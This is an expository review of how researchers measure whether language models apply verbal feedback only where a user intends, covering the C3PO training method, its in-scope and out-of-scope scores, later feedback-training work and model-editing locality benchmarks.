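# Measuring whether language models follow feedback in scope without collateral change

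## What it means to follow feedback in scope

Verbal feedback is a short instruction in ordinary language that asks a language model to change how it behaves in future answers. For example, a user might ask for fewer emojis in emails to a manager, or less explanation around a few lines of code. Most feedback concerns only some prompts. The scope of feedback is the set of prompts the user means it to apply to. A model follows feedback in scope when it does what the user asked on those prompts and behaves as before on all others.

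*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training models with verbal feedback, illustrates the problem with feedback that begins "For specific Python coding questions, respond with only a code snippet". The prompt "Write a basic Queue class in Python" is in scope, so the answer should change from code with explanation to code alone. "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" is out of scope, so its answer should stay the same. "What good C++ libraries are there for trees?" is also out of scope, but it is a near-scope prompt because it resembles the in-scope prompts in being about programming and data structures. Another near-scope prompt asks whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing, which mentions Python but doesn't call for code. A model that had learnt to apply the feedback to any prompt about programming would answer the Queue and Haitian revolution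 prompts correctly but fail on the near-scope ones.

### Two ways to fail

The model can ignore the feedback, writing the Queue class and then adding three paragraphs on how queues work. It can also apply the feedback to out-of-scope prompts, which is called overgeneralization. For example, it might answer the question about C++ libraries with an unwanted block of code, or the question about Haiti with a line of Python that prints a year.

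A test that checks for only one of these failures gives a perfect score to a useless model. The table compares a model that always replies with only code, one that never changes its behavior in response to feedback, and one that does what the user wanted.

| Model | Queue class | C++ libraries | Haitian revolution | Applies feedback in scope | Applies feedback out of scope | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
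| Always obeys | bare code | bare code | bare code | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Never changes | code with explanation | prose | prose | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Follows in scope | bare code | prose | prose | 100% | 0% | 100 |

A test of whether a model follows feedback in scope needs both in-scope and out-of-scope prompts. In-scope prompts alone can't distinguish a model that always applies the feedback from one that follows it properly, and a model that never changes looks perfect on out-of-scope prompts alone. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of preferences held in a model's memory, lists four earlier benchmarks (LaMP, PrefEval, RoleLLM and FollowBench) that test whether a model applies what it has been told but not whether it can refrain from applying it where it doesn't fit. *BenchPreS* measures both how often a model applies a preference that fits the situation and how often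 it applies one that does not. Among the ten models tested, the one with the highest rate of appropriate application also had the highest rate of misapplication.

Selectivity, the last column of the table, is the rate at which a model applies feedback where it belongs minus the rate where it does not. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) use the same subtraction in *PairPref* and note that a model scores zero whether it always uses a preference or never does. Selectivity does not distinguish a model with rates of 90% and 40% from one with 60% and 10%, though users of the first would complain more about feedback applied where it does not belong, and users of the second more about feedback being ignored.

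Giving the two rates equal weight is also a choice. Suppose that 20 of a user's next 1,000 prompts are Python coding questions, and that a model follows the feedback on 90% of those and overgeneralizes on 5% of the others. Its selectivity is 85 points, but it fails to follow the feedback on 2 prompts and misapplies it on 49. When feedback is narrow, a low overgeneralization rate can cause most of the harm.

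### Overgeneralization and other collateral change

Collateral change is any change in behaviour that the person giving feedback did not ask for. Overgeneralization, such as printing bare code in the wrong place, is one kind, but a model can show other kinds without it. After the Python feedback, the model might write a Queue class that crashes on an empty queue, even though the old version handled that case. It might still answer the question about Haiti in prose, but with the wrong year or in a clipped tone.

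Overgeneralization is easier to test for than a lost fact or a colder tone, because the tester knows to look for bare code where it does not belong. Those other changes can appear inside or outside the scope, and the tester must anticipate them to measure them. On out-of-scope prompts, Stephan and colleagues measure how much more or less the new answers adhere to the feedback than the old ones did, because they reason that behaviour is most likely to change in that direction. That is a sensible place to look first, but a wrong date in a prose answer would not change the score.

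Requests about style seem to change other qualities of an answer too. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) prompts models in synthetic dialogues for one style feature at a time, out of 12 that are common in research on conversational agents, and measures how the others change. Asking for conciseness significantly lowered how expert the answers seemed. This result is relevant to the Python example because a bare code snippet is a very concise answer, though an answer can seem less expert without being wrong.

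In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content, then trained five models further on the result. Across four sets of questions with checkable answers, the probability of an incorrect answer rose by 7.43 percentage points on average. A tester who ran only two standard benchmarks, of general knowledge and mathematics, would have found little wrong, because the models scored about as well on them as before, except for one small model that did worse on general knowledge.

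### Where feedback can live, and what "unchanged" means there

Showing whether feedback changed a model requires a baseline, which is the model before it received the feedback. How to obtain that baseline depends on where the feedback is. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey, sorts verbal feedback by when it takes effect and what it modifies. Feedback that a model reads while answering affects a single episode unless it is saved to a memory, while feedback used in training affects all later interactions. The sentence about Python could therefore be in the current prompt, a stored memory or the model's weights.

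When feedback is a sentence in the current prompt, the model reads it together with the question, and the model's weights don't change. The baseline is easy to produce because the same model can answer the same question without the sentence. Stephan and colleagues point out that the text has to accompany every future query, and that as feedback accumulates, prompts grow long and it becomes harder to work out which items apply. Collateral change can still occur when the weights stay the same. When Ibrahim and colleagues used standing instructions in the prompt to ask two models for warmth, accuracy fell, though the drop was smaller and less consistent than after training.

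A stored memory is a note that an assistant keeps about a user between conversations. According to Yoon and colleagues, a widely adopted method is to paste these notes as text at the start of a new conversation, so a memory also ends up in the prompt. The difference is that the sentence about Python, which the user wrote weeks ago, now appears among dozens of other facts and preferences, ahead of a question about Haiti. Some systems first search the stored notes for relevant ones, but *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of over-personalization, documents systems retrieving memories that have nothing to do with the question.

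A tester can learn what a memory changed by removing it and asking again. The cleanest test removes only that memory, since others can also affect the answer. Yoon and colleagues compared how completely models did a writing task with and without preferences in memory. With preferences, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 4.855 to 3.746 on a five-point scale, while GPT-5.2's barely changed.

A model's weights are the numbers that determine what it writes. Developers change them through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a fairly small set of new examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example is a prompt and the answer the model should give, such as a request for a Queue class and a reply containing only the class. Training makes that answer more probable. A preference pair is one prompt with a better and a worse answer, such as the class alone and the class with commentary.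 Training on the pair raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Afterwards, the new behaviour appears without anyone repeating the feedback.

Converting verbal feedback into preference pairs discards its stated scope. Tayal and colleagues rank training methods by how much of the original wording they keep, and place preference methods last because they reduce a verbal judgement to a single number. A preference pair on the Queue class records that bare code won, but omits the words "for specific Python coding questions". A thousand such pairs, all about Python, contain no information on how to answer a question about Haiti, and a general preference for bare code fits them as well as the narrow rule does. Stephan and colleagues therefore add out-of-scope prompts with the old answers to their training data.

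OpenAI saw this kind of spread in its own products. It trained a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT with reinforcement learning, in which a scoring rule rewards some of the model's answers and training makes similar answers more likely. The rule favoured answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the company as saying that it gave these rewards only in the Nerdy condition. Yet The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that Nerdy answers accounted for 66.7% of goblin mentions, so a third came from elsewhere. Some of those were presumably legitimate. But OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports another increase in GPT-5.5, a model that never launched with the personality and whose fine-tuning data contained many examples with the creature words. Nobody had asked for goblins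 even in the Nerdy answers, so the habit was already a collateral change before it spread beyond the Nerdy condition.

When feedback is trained into a model's weights, the model before fine-tuning may not be a sufficient baseline. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, responded to the warmth experiment by fine-tuning models on 15,870 conversations whose replies they left in the original tone. Llama-3.1-8B's score still fell by 0.14 on a test of school mathematics and by 0.09 on a test of truthfulness, both scored from 0 to 1. If they had compared a warm model only with its original, they might have blamed warmth for losses that the training data alone could cause.

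However, Ibrahim and colleagues ran their own control, fine-tuning two larger models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold tone. Error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, which suggests that warmth does matter. The two controls used different models and very different amounts of data, so they do not settle the dispute, but they do establish a standard for the Python case. Alongside the model trained on the feedback, a careful tester would train a second copy on the same prompts with ordinary answers, and attribute to the feedback only the losses that the second copy does not share.

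Wherever the feedback appears, the tester has to decide which differences between answers count as changes. An unchanged answer can't be defined as one that matches word for word, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. A model that answers the question about Haiti twice will often phrase its answer in two ways.

### Who decides whether an answer complied

A short program could score responses to feedback asking for only code, since it just has to check for text outside the snippet. Stephan and colleagues wrote similar simple rules for 14 pieces of feedback, including some about length or the use of certain words. Feedback asking for more metaphors needs a reader to score it, and researchers mostly use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers according to written instructions.

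In *RLVF*, GPT-4 judges the prompt, the feedback, and an answer each from the baseline model and the changed model. It writes two or three sentences of explanation and then a score from 1 to 5, where 3 means both answers implement the feedback equally well and 1 and 5 mean one does so much better. Because the score compares the two answers, the changed model gets no credit for answering the Queue prompt with bare code if the baseline model already did so.

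Evaluating whether a model follows feedback in scope means checking both whether an answer applies the feedback and whether it should have. The second check needs a gold label, which is the benchmark's stated answer on whether the feedback should apply in a given case. Yoon and colleagues used an LLM judge for the first check but took their gold labels from people, because language models had labelled the context-dependent cases inconsistently in preliminary trials.

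### Scope as a matter of judgement

People do not always agree on gold labels either. "Work emails" may or may not include a note to a colleague who is also a friend. The Python feedback has doubtful cases too. "Why does my Queue class raise an error?" is certainly a Python coding question, but a bare snippet would answer it poorly. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) instructs a model to suppress a preference that would conflict with, among other things, "the user's actual intent". A one-sentence request often leaves that intent unclear, and two users could write the same sentence with different scopes in mind.

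Test designers tend to exclude such borderline cases. Stephan and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to write in-scope prompts so clearly within the topic that a person would always have to edit the answer, and near-scope prompts so clearly outside it that a person never would. Yoon and colleagues dropped 10 of 49 candidate situations, including negotiating shared responsibilities with an ex-partner. They then removed the 5.7% of candidate preferences on which their three annotators, all co-authors, did not agree. Because the remaining cases are clear, errors are easy to interpret, but a model could pass every one and still misjudge a borderline case such as the note to the friend.

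Researchers have used several methods to test whether models follow feedback where it applies and stay unchanged elsewhere. Some train one piece of feedback into a model and compare its answers before and after. Others borrow tests from model editing, which aims to change a single fact and leave the rest alone. Others put preferences in a model's memory and observe where they affect its answers. Researchers also run open-ended searches for changes that nobody thought to list. How much we can learn from these tests about ordinary use depends on who wrote the feedback and the test prompts, how many prompts there were, and how often the judge is wrong.

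## Experiments that train one piece of feedback into a model

Scoring answers both inside and outside the scope of verbal feedback began as a way to compare training methods. Stephan and colleagues wanted to train a single sentence of feedback into a model's weights without changing the model's behavior where the feedback didn't apply, and they needed to measure whether they had succeeded. Earlier methods for training written rules into models, such as Constitutional AI, mostly dealt with rules that apply everywhere, so testing outside the scope would have had little point.

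The researchers used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model with seven billion parameters, and 100 pieces of feedback, half written by the researchers and half by GPT-4. Their method, Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization (C3PO), first turns a sentence of feedback into training examples. It then trains the model on them with a loss that treats in-scope and out-of-scope prompts differently.

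### From one sentence to a training set

A request such as "Be more concise when emailing my boss Jared" comes with no examples of emails to Jared or other prompts, so C3PO uses GPT-4 to generate them. GPT-4 first names categories of prompts that are slightly broader than the feedback's topic, so that they include prompts just outside its scope. For the request to answer Python coding questions with bare code, two of the categories were "Data structures in various languages" and "Statistical computing in different environments". A category such as "Python syntax" would be too narrow to include prompts outside the scope.

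Within each category, GPT-4 then writes in-scope and near-scope prompts. The near-scope prompts are harder to write, so GPT-4 first notes what it may and may not mention, drafts the prompts, and then revises any that are about the topic it should avoid. The instructions include a worked example in which that topic is the quality of Airbus airplanes. One draft asks for a news story about an Airbus crash caused by a quality fault, and the revision changes the airplane to a Boeing.

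Stephan and colleagues drew one fixed set of general out-of-scope prompts at random from the Open Instruction Generalist dataset, a public collection that includes mathematics, question answering and chat. They used the same set for every piece of feedback, which takes little effort but could produce some wrong labels. For example, one piece of feedback is to use an emoji or two "whenever you talk about Biology", and a biology question in the general set would be wrongly labelled out of scope. They mention no filter for such cases.

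Each piece of feedback had 960 near-scope prompts and 960 general prompts. The near-scope prompts covered 32 categories, with 30 prompts in each. Stephan and colleagues used 80% of the prompts in each category for training and validation, and the rest for testing.

The baseline model then answers every prompt. Its answers to the near-scope and general prompts are used unchanged as the answers the trained model should keep giving. For each in-scope prompt, the baseline model receives its original answer and the feedback, then rewrites the answer to fit the feedback, following instructions to keep everything that matters for answering the prompt correctly. This yields a preference pair in which the rewritten answer is preferred to the original.

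In this scheme, GPT-4 writes the prompts and the baseline model, Mistral, writes the answers. Training the model on its own wording limits how far its style can drift towards GPT-4's, but it also means the training data can be no better than the baseline model's understanding of the feedback. If Mistral takes "use London gangster vernacular" to mean adding "mate" to every sentence, the trained model will learn to do that.

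### The C3PO loss

A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. The C3PO loss has three terms, one for each set of prompts:

L_C3PO = L_DPO(in-scope pairs) + λ₁ · L_SFT(general prompts) + λ₂ · L_SFT(near-scope prompts)

The term L_DPO comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on preference pairs. For a prompt x with better answer y⁺ and worse answer y⁻ it is

−log σ( β · [ log( π_new(y⁺|x) / π_old(y⁺|x) ) − log( π_new(y⁻|x) / π_old(y⁻|x) ) ] )

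Here π_old and π_new are the probabilities that the baseline model and the trained model give to an answer, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, which Stephan and colleagues set to 0.1. Before training, the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If training makes bare code ten times as probable on the Queue prompt and code with commentary a tenth as probable, the bracket rises to 4.6 but the loss falls only to about 0.49. Most of the loss therefore remains after a large change in behaviour, and training continues to push in the same direction.

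The two L_SFT terms reward imitation of the baseline model. Each is the negative logarithm of the probability that the trained model gives to the baseline model's answer, so it falls as the trained model becomes more likely to repeat that answer. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much these terms count relative to following the feedback. Stephan and colleagues chose 0.2 for general prompts and 0.1 for near-scope prompts after trying a grid of values on ten of the feedbacks. Both weights had to be above zero. Raising the near-scope weight beyond 0.1 cut adherence drastically and reduced overgeneralization only a little. This would be expected if the model can't cleanly tell a Python question from a C++ question, because training it to keep its baseline answer to one would also make it more likely to keep its baseline answer to the other.

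Why the imitation terms matter becomes clearer from a piece of theory in the paper's appendix. All the better answers come from one process, the model rewriting with the feedback in view (call its probabilities π⁺), and all the worse answers come from another, the model answering as usual (π⁻). Given two answers y and y′, one from each process, Bayes' rule gives the probability that y is the rewritten one:

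π⁺(y)π⁻(y′) / [ π⁺(y)π⁻(y′) + π⁺(y′)π⁻(y) ]

This has the form of the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice in which every option has a score and the chance of winning depends on the difference between two scores. The score of an answer here is log(π⁺/π⁻), that is, how much more probable the feedback made it. Putting that score into the known solution for DPO gives the model that training would reach if it ran to its optimum:

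π_optimal(y|x) ∝ π⁺(y|x)^(1/β) / π⁻(y|x)^((1−β)/β)

With β = 1, the trained model copies the rewriting process. With β = 0.1, the formula becomes π⁺ to the tenth power divided by π⁻ to the ninth, which exaggerates every difference between the two. Suppose the model always writes either bare code or code with commentary, and writes bare code 20% of the time by default and 60% of the time when it rewrites with the feedback in view. At the optimum, bare code would be about 15 million times as likely as code with commentary. One pass through the data will not move a model nearly that far, but it pushes the model in that direction. The DPO term amplifies the effect of the feedback on in-scope prompts and does nothing to keep the model's behavior unchanged on other prompts.

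### Scoring the answers

Each score compares the new answer with the baseline model's answer to the same prompt. When a simple rule can check whether an answer follows the feedback, the score is 1 if only the new answer complies, −1 if only the baseline answer complies, and 0 if both or neither do. For other feedback, Stephan and colleagues rescale GPT-4's five-point rating to the same range.

The in-scope score, S_in, is the mean of these scores over the in-scope test prompts, averaged over all feedbacks. It measures the gain in adherence over the baseline model, so if the baseline already skips the greeting in half of its text messages to friends, feedback that forbids greetings can have an S_in of at most 0.5.

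The out-of-scope score, S_out, is the mean of the absolute values of the scores on prompts where the feedback should change nothing. The combined score gives both halves equal weight:

S_overall = (S_in + 1 − S_out) / 2

Suppose four in-scope prompts score 1, 0.5, 0 and 1, and four out-of-scope prompts score 0, 0.5, −0.5 and 0. Then S_in is 2.5/4 = 0.625, S_out is 1/4 = 0.25, and S_overall is (0.625 + 0.75)/2 = 0.6875.

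Without the absolute value, the 0.5 and the −0.5 would cancel and S_out would be 0, as if nothing had changed outside the scope, even though two of the model's four answers did change. With the feedback about emojis and biology, for example, an answer about physics might have gained emojis and a birthday message might have lost them, when the user asked for neither change.

But the absolute value also stops random differences between two answers from cancelling, so an unchanged model can still get an S_out above zero if GPT-4 happens to pick one sample over another. Stephan and colleagues do not report how the baseline model scores against a second sample of its own answers, which would show how much of each S_out is noise.

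### Results on Mistral 7B

Stephan and colleagues compared C3PO with five alternatives. Two do not change the model's weights. The in-context method puts the feedback in the prompt and tells the model to apply it only where it fits, and the chain-of-thought version has the model first write two or three sentences on whether the feedback applies. Context distillation fine-tunes the model to produce the rewritten answers on in-scope prompts, and a variant "with negatives" also trains it to repeat its old answers on out-of-scope prompts. Plain DPO trains on the preference pairs without the imitation terms. In the table, S_out averages over general and near-scope prompts, and the last column is S_overall minus 0.5.

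| Method | S_in | S_out | S_overall | Gain over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 | 0.087 |
| In-context, chain of thought | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 | 0.078 |
| Context distillation | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.6005 | 0.1005 |
| Context distillation with negatives | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 | 0.117 |
| DPO | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.4045 | −0.0955 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.7065 | 0.2065 |

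The last column is not in the paper but follows from the definition of S_overall, which equals 1/2 + (S_in − S_out)/2. A model that never changes has an S_in and an S_out of 0, so its S_overall is 0.5. A model that applies the feedback to every prompt also scores 0.5 if its baseline never did so unasked, because S_in and S_out are then both 1. The scale runs from −0.5 to 1, so giving no feedback already yields a score two thirds of the way up. The in-context method's S_overall of 0.587 is therefore only a little better than leaving the model alone, though it looks like a passing score. The difference S_in − S_out serves the same purpose here as selectivity in tests that count how often a model applies a preference.

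DPO without the imitation terms does worse than leaving the model untrained. It changed answers outside the scope more than any other method and had the lowest adherence inside it, although it learnt from the same rewritten answers as context distillation. A possible reason is that the DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers move relative to each other. The loss can therefore fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. The lost probability goes to other text, which may be unwanted. A sample answer in the appendix fits this explanation. After feedback to use a question-and-answer format in brochures for a healthcare clinic, the DPO model responded to a prompt about developing an insurance chatbot with a long series of questions about how the chatbot "handles" different things, each with nearly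 the same reply.

Two comparisons in the table isolate the effects of C3PO's parts. Adding the imitation terms to DPO lowers S_out from 0.517 to 0.150 and raises S_in from 0.326 to 0.563. Training the model to repeat its old answers on other prompts evidently also helped it write properly on in-scope ones. Context distillation with negatives also imitates the old answers out of scope, but it learns only from the better answer in each in-scope pair. C3PO trains on both answers, which raises S_in by 0.196 and worsens S_out by 0.017.

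The chain-of-thought result is probably the one least likely to hold for current models. Asking Mistral to consider whether the feedback was relevant halved the out-of-scope change, but it also lowered S_in from 0.677 to 0.402, so the model had become more reluctant to apply the feedback both in and out of scope. A seven-billion-parameter model from 2023 is poor at judging relevance, and current models that reason at length before answering might gain much more from the same step.

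C3PO's overall score also depends on weighting S_in and S_out equally. C3PO has a lower S_in than the in-context method, but a user would prefer the in-context method only if they cared about in-scope prompts more than three times as much as the others. If a unit of S_out does as much harm as a unit of S_in does good, C3PO beats an unchanged model only when out-of-scope prompts carry less than 3.75 times the weight of in-scope ones (0.563 divided by 0.150). For feedback about emails to one person, nearly all of a user's prompts are out of scope. The 3.75 threshold is too low, because half of the weight in S_out is on near-scope prompts, which are rare in ordinary use, and some of the score is noise, but an S_out of 0.150 is still not small.

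### The claim of a 30% reduction

In their abstract, Stephan and colleagues claim that C3PO follows feedback about as well as in-context baselines "while reducing overgeneralization by 30%". They repeat the figure in the abstract of the conference version and on the project's web page, but they never derive it in the text of the paper.

The 30% figure does not match the table. Compared with the in-context method, S_out fell from 0.503 to 0.150, a drop of 35 points, or 70%. Compared with the chain-of-thought version, it fell from 0.246 to 0.150, a drop of about 10 points, or 39%. No other row gives 30% either. The figure may come from an earlier set of results, or it may be a loose rounding of the 35 points. Most readers will take it as a relative change, and read that way it understates the reduction.

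The other half of the sentence describes C3PO more favorably than the table supports. C3PO's S_in is 0.563 against 0.677, a loss of about a sixth, and the error ranges do not overlap. The introduction's separate claim that C3PO outperforms earlier methods by over 10% when both criteria count is correct, since its S_overall of 0.7065 is 14.5% higher than the best earlier score of 0.617.

### Merging two feedbacks, and a stricter constraint

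People give more than one piece of feedback, so Stephan and colleagues tested whether a model could follow two at once. They trained each model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small set of additions to them. This let them train on two pieces of feedback separately and then add both sets of additions to the same model. They tried this with 10 pairs and found virtually no loss of adherence and no change in out-of-scope behaviour compared with using each piece of feedback alone.

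Ten pairs are a small sample, and a regular user would build up far more than two pieces of feedback in a year. Some pairs are also more likely to interfere with each other than others. Feedback about rhymed haiku has little to do with feedback about vegetarian dinners, but the list also includes feedback to be very casual in work messages on Slack and feedback to write "&" for "and" in Slack messages to four named colleagues, which can both apply to the same message. Stephan and colleagues leave open whether one can keep adding feedback in this way.

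In a further experiment, Stephan and colleagues replaced the imitation terms with a stricter constraint, full knowledge distillation. Imitation raises the probability of one sampled answer, whereas full knowledge distillation compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next word, at every point in the answer, and penalizes any difference. With this constraint, adherence on in-scope prompts fell substantially, and they suggest that some subtle changes to the model's probabilities outside the scope may be useful.

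If a model has to be free to shift its probabilities a little everywhere in order to learn anything in one place, testers can't reasonably require its distribution over other answers to stay identical. They can require those answers to stay the same in the respects that users care about, but someone has to specify what those respects are.

### What the scores leave out

S_out is the narrowest measure of this because it counts only movement towards or away from the feedback. A wrong date in the answer about Haiti would not change it.

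S_in has the same limit inside the scope. In the appendix, C3PO's answer to an in-scope prompt for the healthcare brochure adopts the question-and-answer format. But the first reply ends with "These programs include:" and moves on to the next question without naming a program. The baseline model had listed six topics. C3PO's answer also repeats one sentence about reaching a larger audience almost word for word. A judge who looks only at the format would give this answer full marks. The appendix prints only this one sample, so it can't show how common such losses are.

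Stephan and colleagues seem to have intended a broader check, since the appendix contains a prompt that asks GPT-4 to compare two answers for helpfulness and doesn't mention the feedback. The paper reports no results from this prompt. It does mention that training with a LoRA rank above 64 degraded the answers of every method, but gives no numbers.

A helpfulness score would have been hard to interpret in scope anyway, because obeying some of the feedback makes a model look unhelpful. One piece of feedback asks for only gibberish when the subject is dinosaurs, and another asks the model to refuse calculus questions and tell the user that they should already know. Out of scope, a drop in helpfulness would be collateral change.

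More recent work on fine-tuning has tests that would cover part of this gap. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) is about choosing training examples that improve a target skill while changing the model as little as possible elsewhere. In one setting, the target is IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check, and drift is measured on MMLU, an unrelated test of knowledge and reasoning. The best result is the one closest to zero, so an unexpected improvement counts as drift just as a loss does, similar to the absolute value in S_out. Each design would miss changes that the other could catch. A knowledge test could catch a lost fact, but it would miss the emojis in the physics answer, and it contains no prompts close to the target.

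*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) also uses standard benchmarks to look for unintended effects, in this case of training models on answers that reflect written ethical frameworks. It adds a measure of how similar each test prompt is to the nearest training prompt. The C3PO test prompts come from the same GPT-4 requests and the same categories as the training prompts, so the two sets are probably very alike. A low S_out on near-scope prompts shows that the model learnt the boundary set by GPT-4's prompts in those 32 categories, but it is weaker evidence about kinds of prompts that GPT-4 did not generate.

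### Later methods for training on verbal feedback

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of this experiment on a newer model. This gap matters most for the in-context rows, because those results depend on how well the model judges relevance, and models have become much better at this since Mistral 7B. Not many other papers have used the approach either. *More Than a Score* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems that learn from written critiques, mentions building synthetic preference data "while constraining changes in unrelated contexts" as one way to train on feedback. It gives a single reference for this, and the description fits C3PO.

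Most later work that trains on verbal feedback has a different purpose. The feedback is a critique of one answer, and the aim is to get better answers in general. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, object to methods that turn a critique into a number. "Redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" might both become 0.8, though they describe quite different answers. Their feedback-conditional policy keeps the words. It trains a model to produce an answer o given both the prompt x and the feedback c that the answer received, so that

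π_new(o|x, c) ∝ π_old(o|x) · p(c|x, o)

where p(c|x, o) is the probability that the answer would draw that feedback. In their example, one program for flattening a list is compact but handles only one level of nesting, and another handles any nesting but is wordy. After training, a user can place the feedback they would like to give ("compact and simple, and works for any nesting") in front of the prompt, and the model should write an answer likely to earn it.

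According to Luo and colleagues, this method matches or beats two strong methods that train on numerical rewards. But a user who wanted to stop emojis in emails to a manager would still have to include the desired feedback with each prompt. Also, a critique of one list-flattening program applies only to that program, so it has no natural set of near-scope prompts for testing.

Much the same applies to *Critique-GRPO* (2025), which adds written critiques to training on reasoning problems. The critiques let models correct answers to problems they had failed on all four attempts. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) instead trains the general skill of using feedback. After training on conversations with a teacher, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a difficult set of mathematics problems when Flash received feedback along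 the way. A model trained this way might also be better at confining feedback to its scope, or it might be more likely to apply feedback outside that scope. A mathematics benchmark can't distinguish these possibilities, because feedback on a problem always applies to that problem.

Researchers also have less reason than before to change a model's weights. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) points to evidence that methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as rewriting the prompt in response to feedback, can adapt a system with fewer examples than training needs. In their survey, Tayal and colleagues list the loss of information when words become a training signal and the quality of the filter that selects examples as challenges of training on verbal feedback, but they do not list overgeneralization.

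*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) comes closest to the case of a user correcting a model over time. Small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, attempted 30 simulated tasks a day, such as buying a product in an online shop. Each night they trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The experiments covered 127 such "lives", lasting from two weeks to a year, and the model was tested at regular intervals on a fixed set of tasks that never appeared in training.

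Models that judged their own work improved at first and then declined. Judging by the user's reaction was not reliably better, because people are polite. One version of the judge counted thanks for a failed attempt as approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night of training on such lessons. A more careful version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to those trained on true outcomes. By day 60 they had declined to the level of the models that judged themselves, even though their lessons were still mostly sound. In a customer service simulation where the customer could not see whether the task had succeeded, 80% of the examples the model learnt from were failures for which the customer had thanked it.

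Stephan and colleagues start from a clear sentence of feedback, train once and test once, so none of these problems can arise in their design. Kongsilp's results give reason to doubt that a good score on the first day would last through weeks of further training. But Kongsilp's exams measure success at the task, not whether a lesson from one kind of purchase spread to another. Measuring S_in and S_out again at each exam would show whether trained-in feedback fades, spreads or stays where the user wanted it, but nobody appears to have done that yet.

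## Tests borrowed from model editing

Model editing means trying to change one fact or behaviour in a trained model without retraining it. For example, a developer may want an older question-answering model to name the new prime minister but answer unrelated questions as before. Researchers needed a measure of scope from the start, because a new fact changes the right answer to more questions than the one being edited. By 2022 they had definitions of scope, near-scope test prompts and scores for collateral change. They later found that several of their scores had been too high, and tests of verbal feedback can have the same faults.

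### The scope of an edit

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, call the instruction for a change an edit descriptor. It can be a question with its new answer, such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". The edit's scope is the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit affects. It includes rewordings of the question and questions whose answers follow from the new fact, such as "True or False: Theresa May is the UK PM". If the model must reason from the edit to the answer, they call the input a hard in-scope example. A hard out-of-scope example is what feedback research would call a near-scope prompt, such as a question about the class of USS Sumner after an edit to the class of another warship, USS Lawrence.

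Mitchell and colleagues use "drawdown" for the damage an edit does to a model's performance on out-of-scope inputs. In their easier test, they drew those inputs at random, which produced questions like "What continent is Mount Whillans found on?", whose answers almost any editing method would leave unchanged. For the harder test, they used a sentence-embedding model, which turns each question into a list of numbers, to find questions with numbers close to those of the edited question. They accept that the correct scope of an edit may be ambiguous, so in practice whoever builds the dataset decides it.

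One of their datasets resembles verbal feedback because a descriptor such as "Topic: bananas Sentiment: negative" describes a behaviour without supplying an example answer. Before the edit, a small chat model's reply expressed love for bananas. Afterwards, its replies described them as too sweet or mentioned an allergy. Either of these later replies is acceptable, so a tester can't check for a single right answer.

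Their own editor, SERAC, leaves the original model's weights unchanged. It stores the descriptors, and a classifier estimates the probability that a new input falls within the scope of each one. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second model answers using the corresponding descriptor. Otherwise, the original model answers. SERAC can therefore overgeneralize only when the classifier accepts a prompt it should have rejected. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (2022) similarly uses one step to determine whether a patch of the form "if c, then q" applies and another to work out what follows from it. One to seven patches matched or outperformed fine-tuning on up to 100 examples.

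*DUNE* (Akyürek, Pan and colleagues, 2023) widened the definition of an edit to any natural-language expression that asks for a change in a model's outputs. The benchmark includes requests to remove bias and correct faulty reasoning, and the definition also covers "no emojis in emails to my boss". Models that looked up relevant text and read it with the prompt could beat specialised editing methods, but neither approach solved the benchmark.

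### Neighbourhood prompts and the locality formula

Most editing research has focused on facts, which are easier to check. The CounterFact dataset, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), has 21,919 records, each built around a false statement to edit into the model. One such statement is that the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English. The model gave these statements a low probability before the edit, so if it then gives them a higher probability than the true ones, the edit must be the cause.

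Each record comes with neighbourhood prompts about other subjects for whom the old answer is true. Montesquieu was also a native French speaker, so the edited model should still complete "The native language of Montesquieu is" with "French". It passes if it gives "French" a higher probability than "English", and the share of passes is the Neighbourhood Score.

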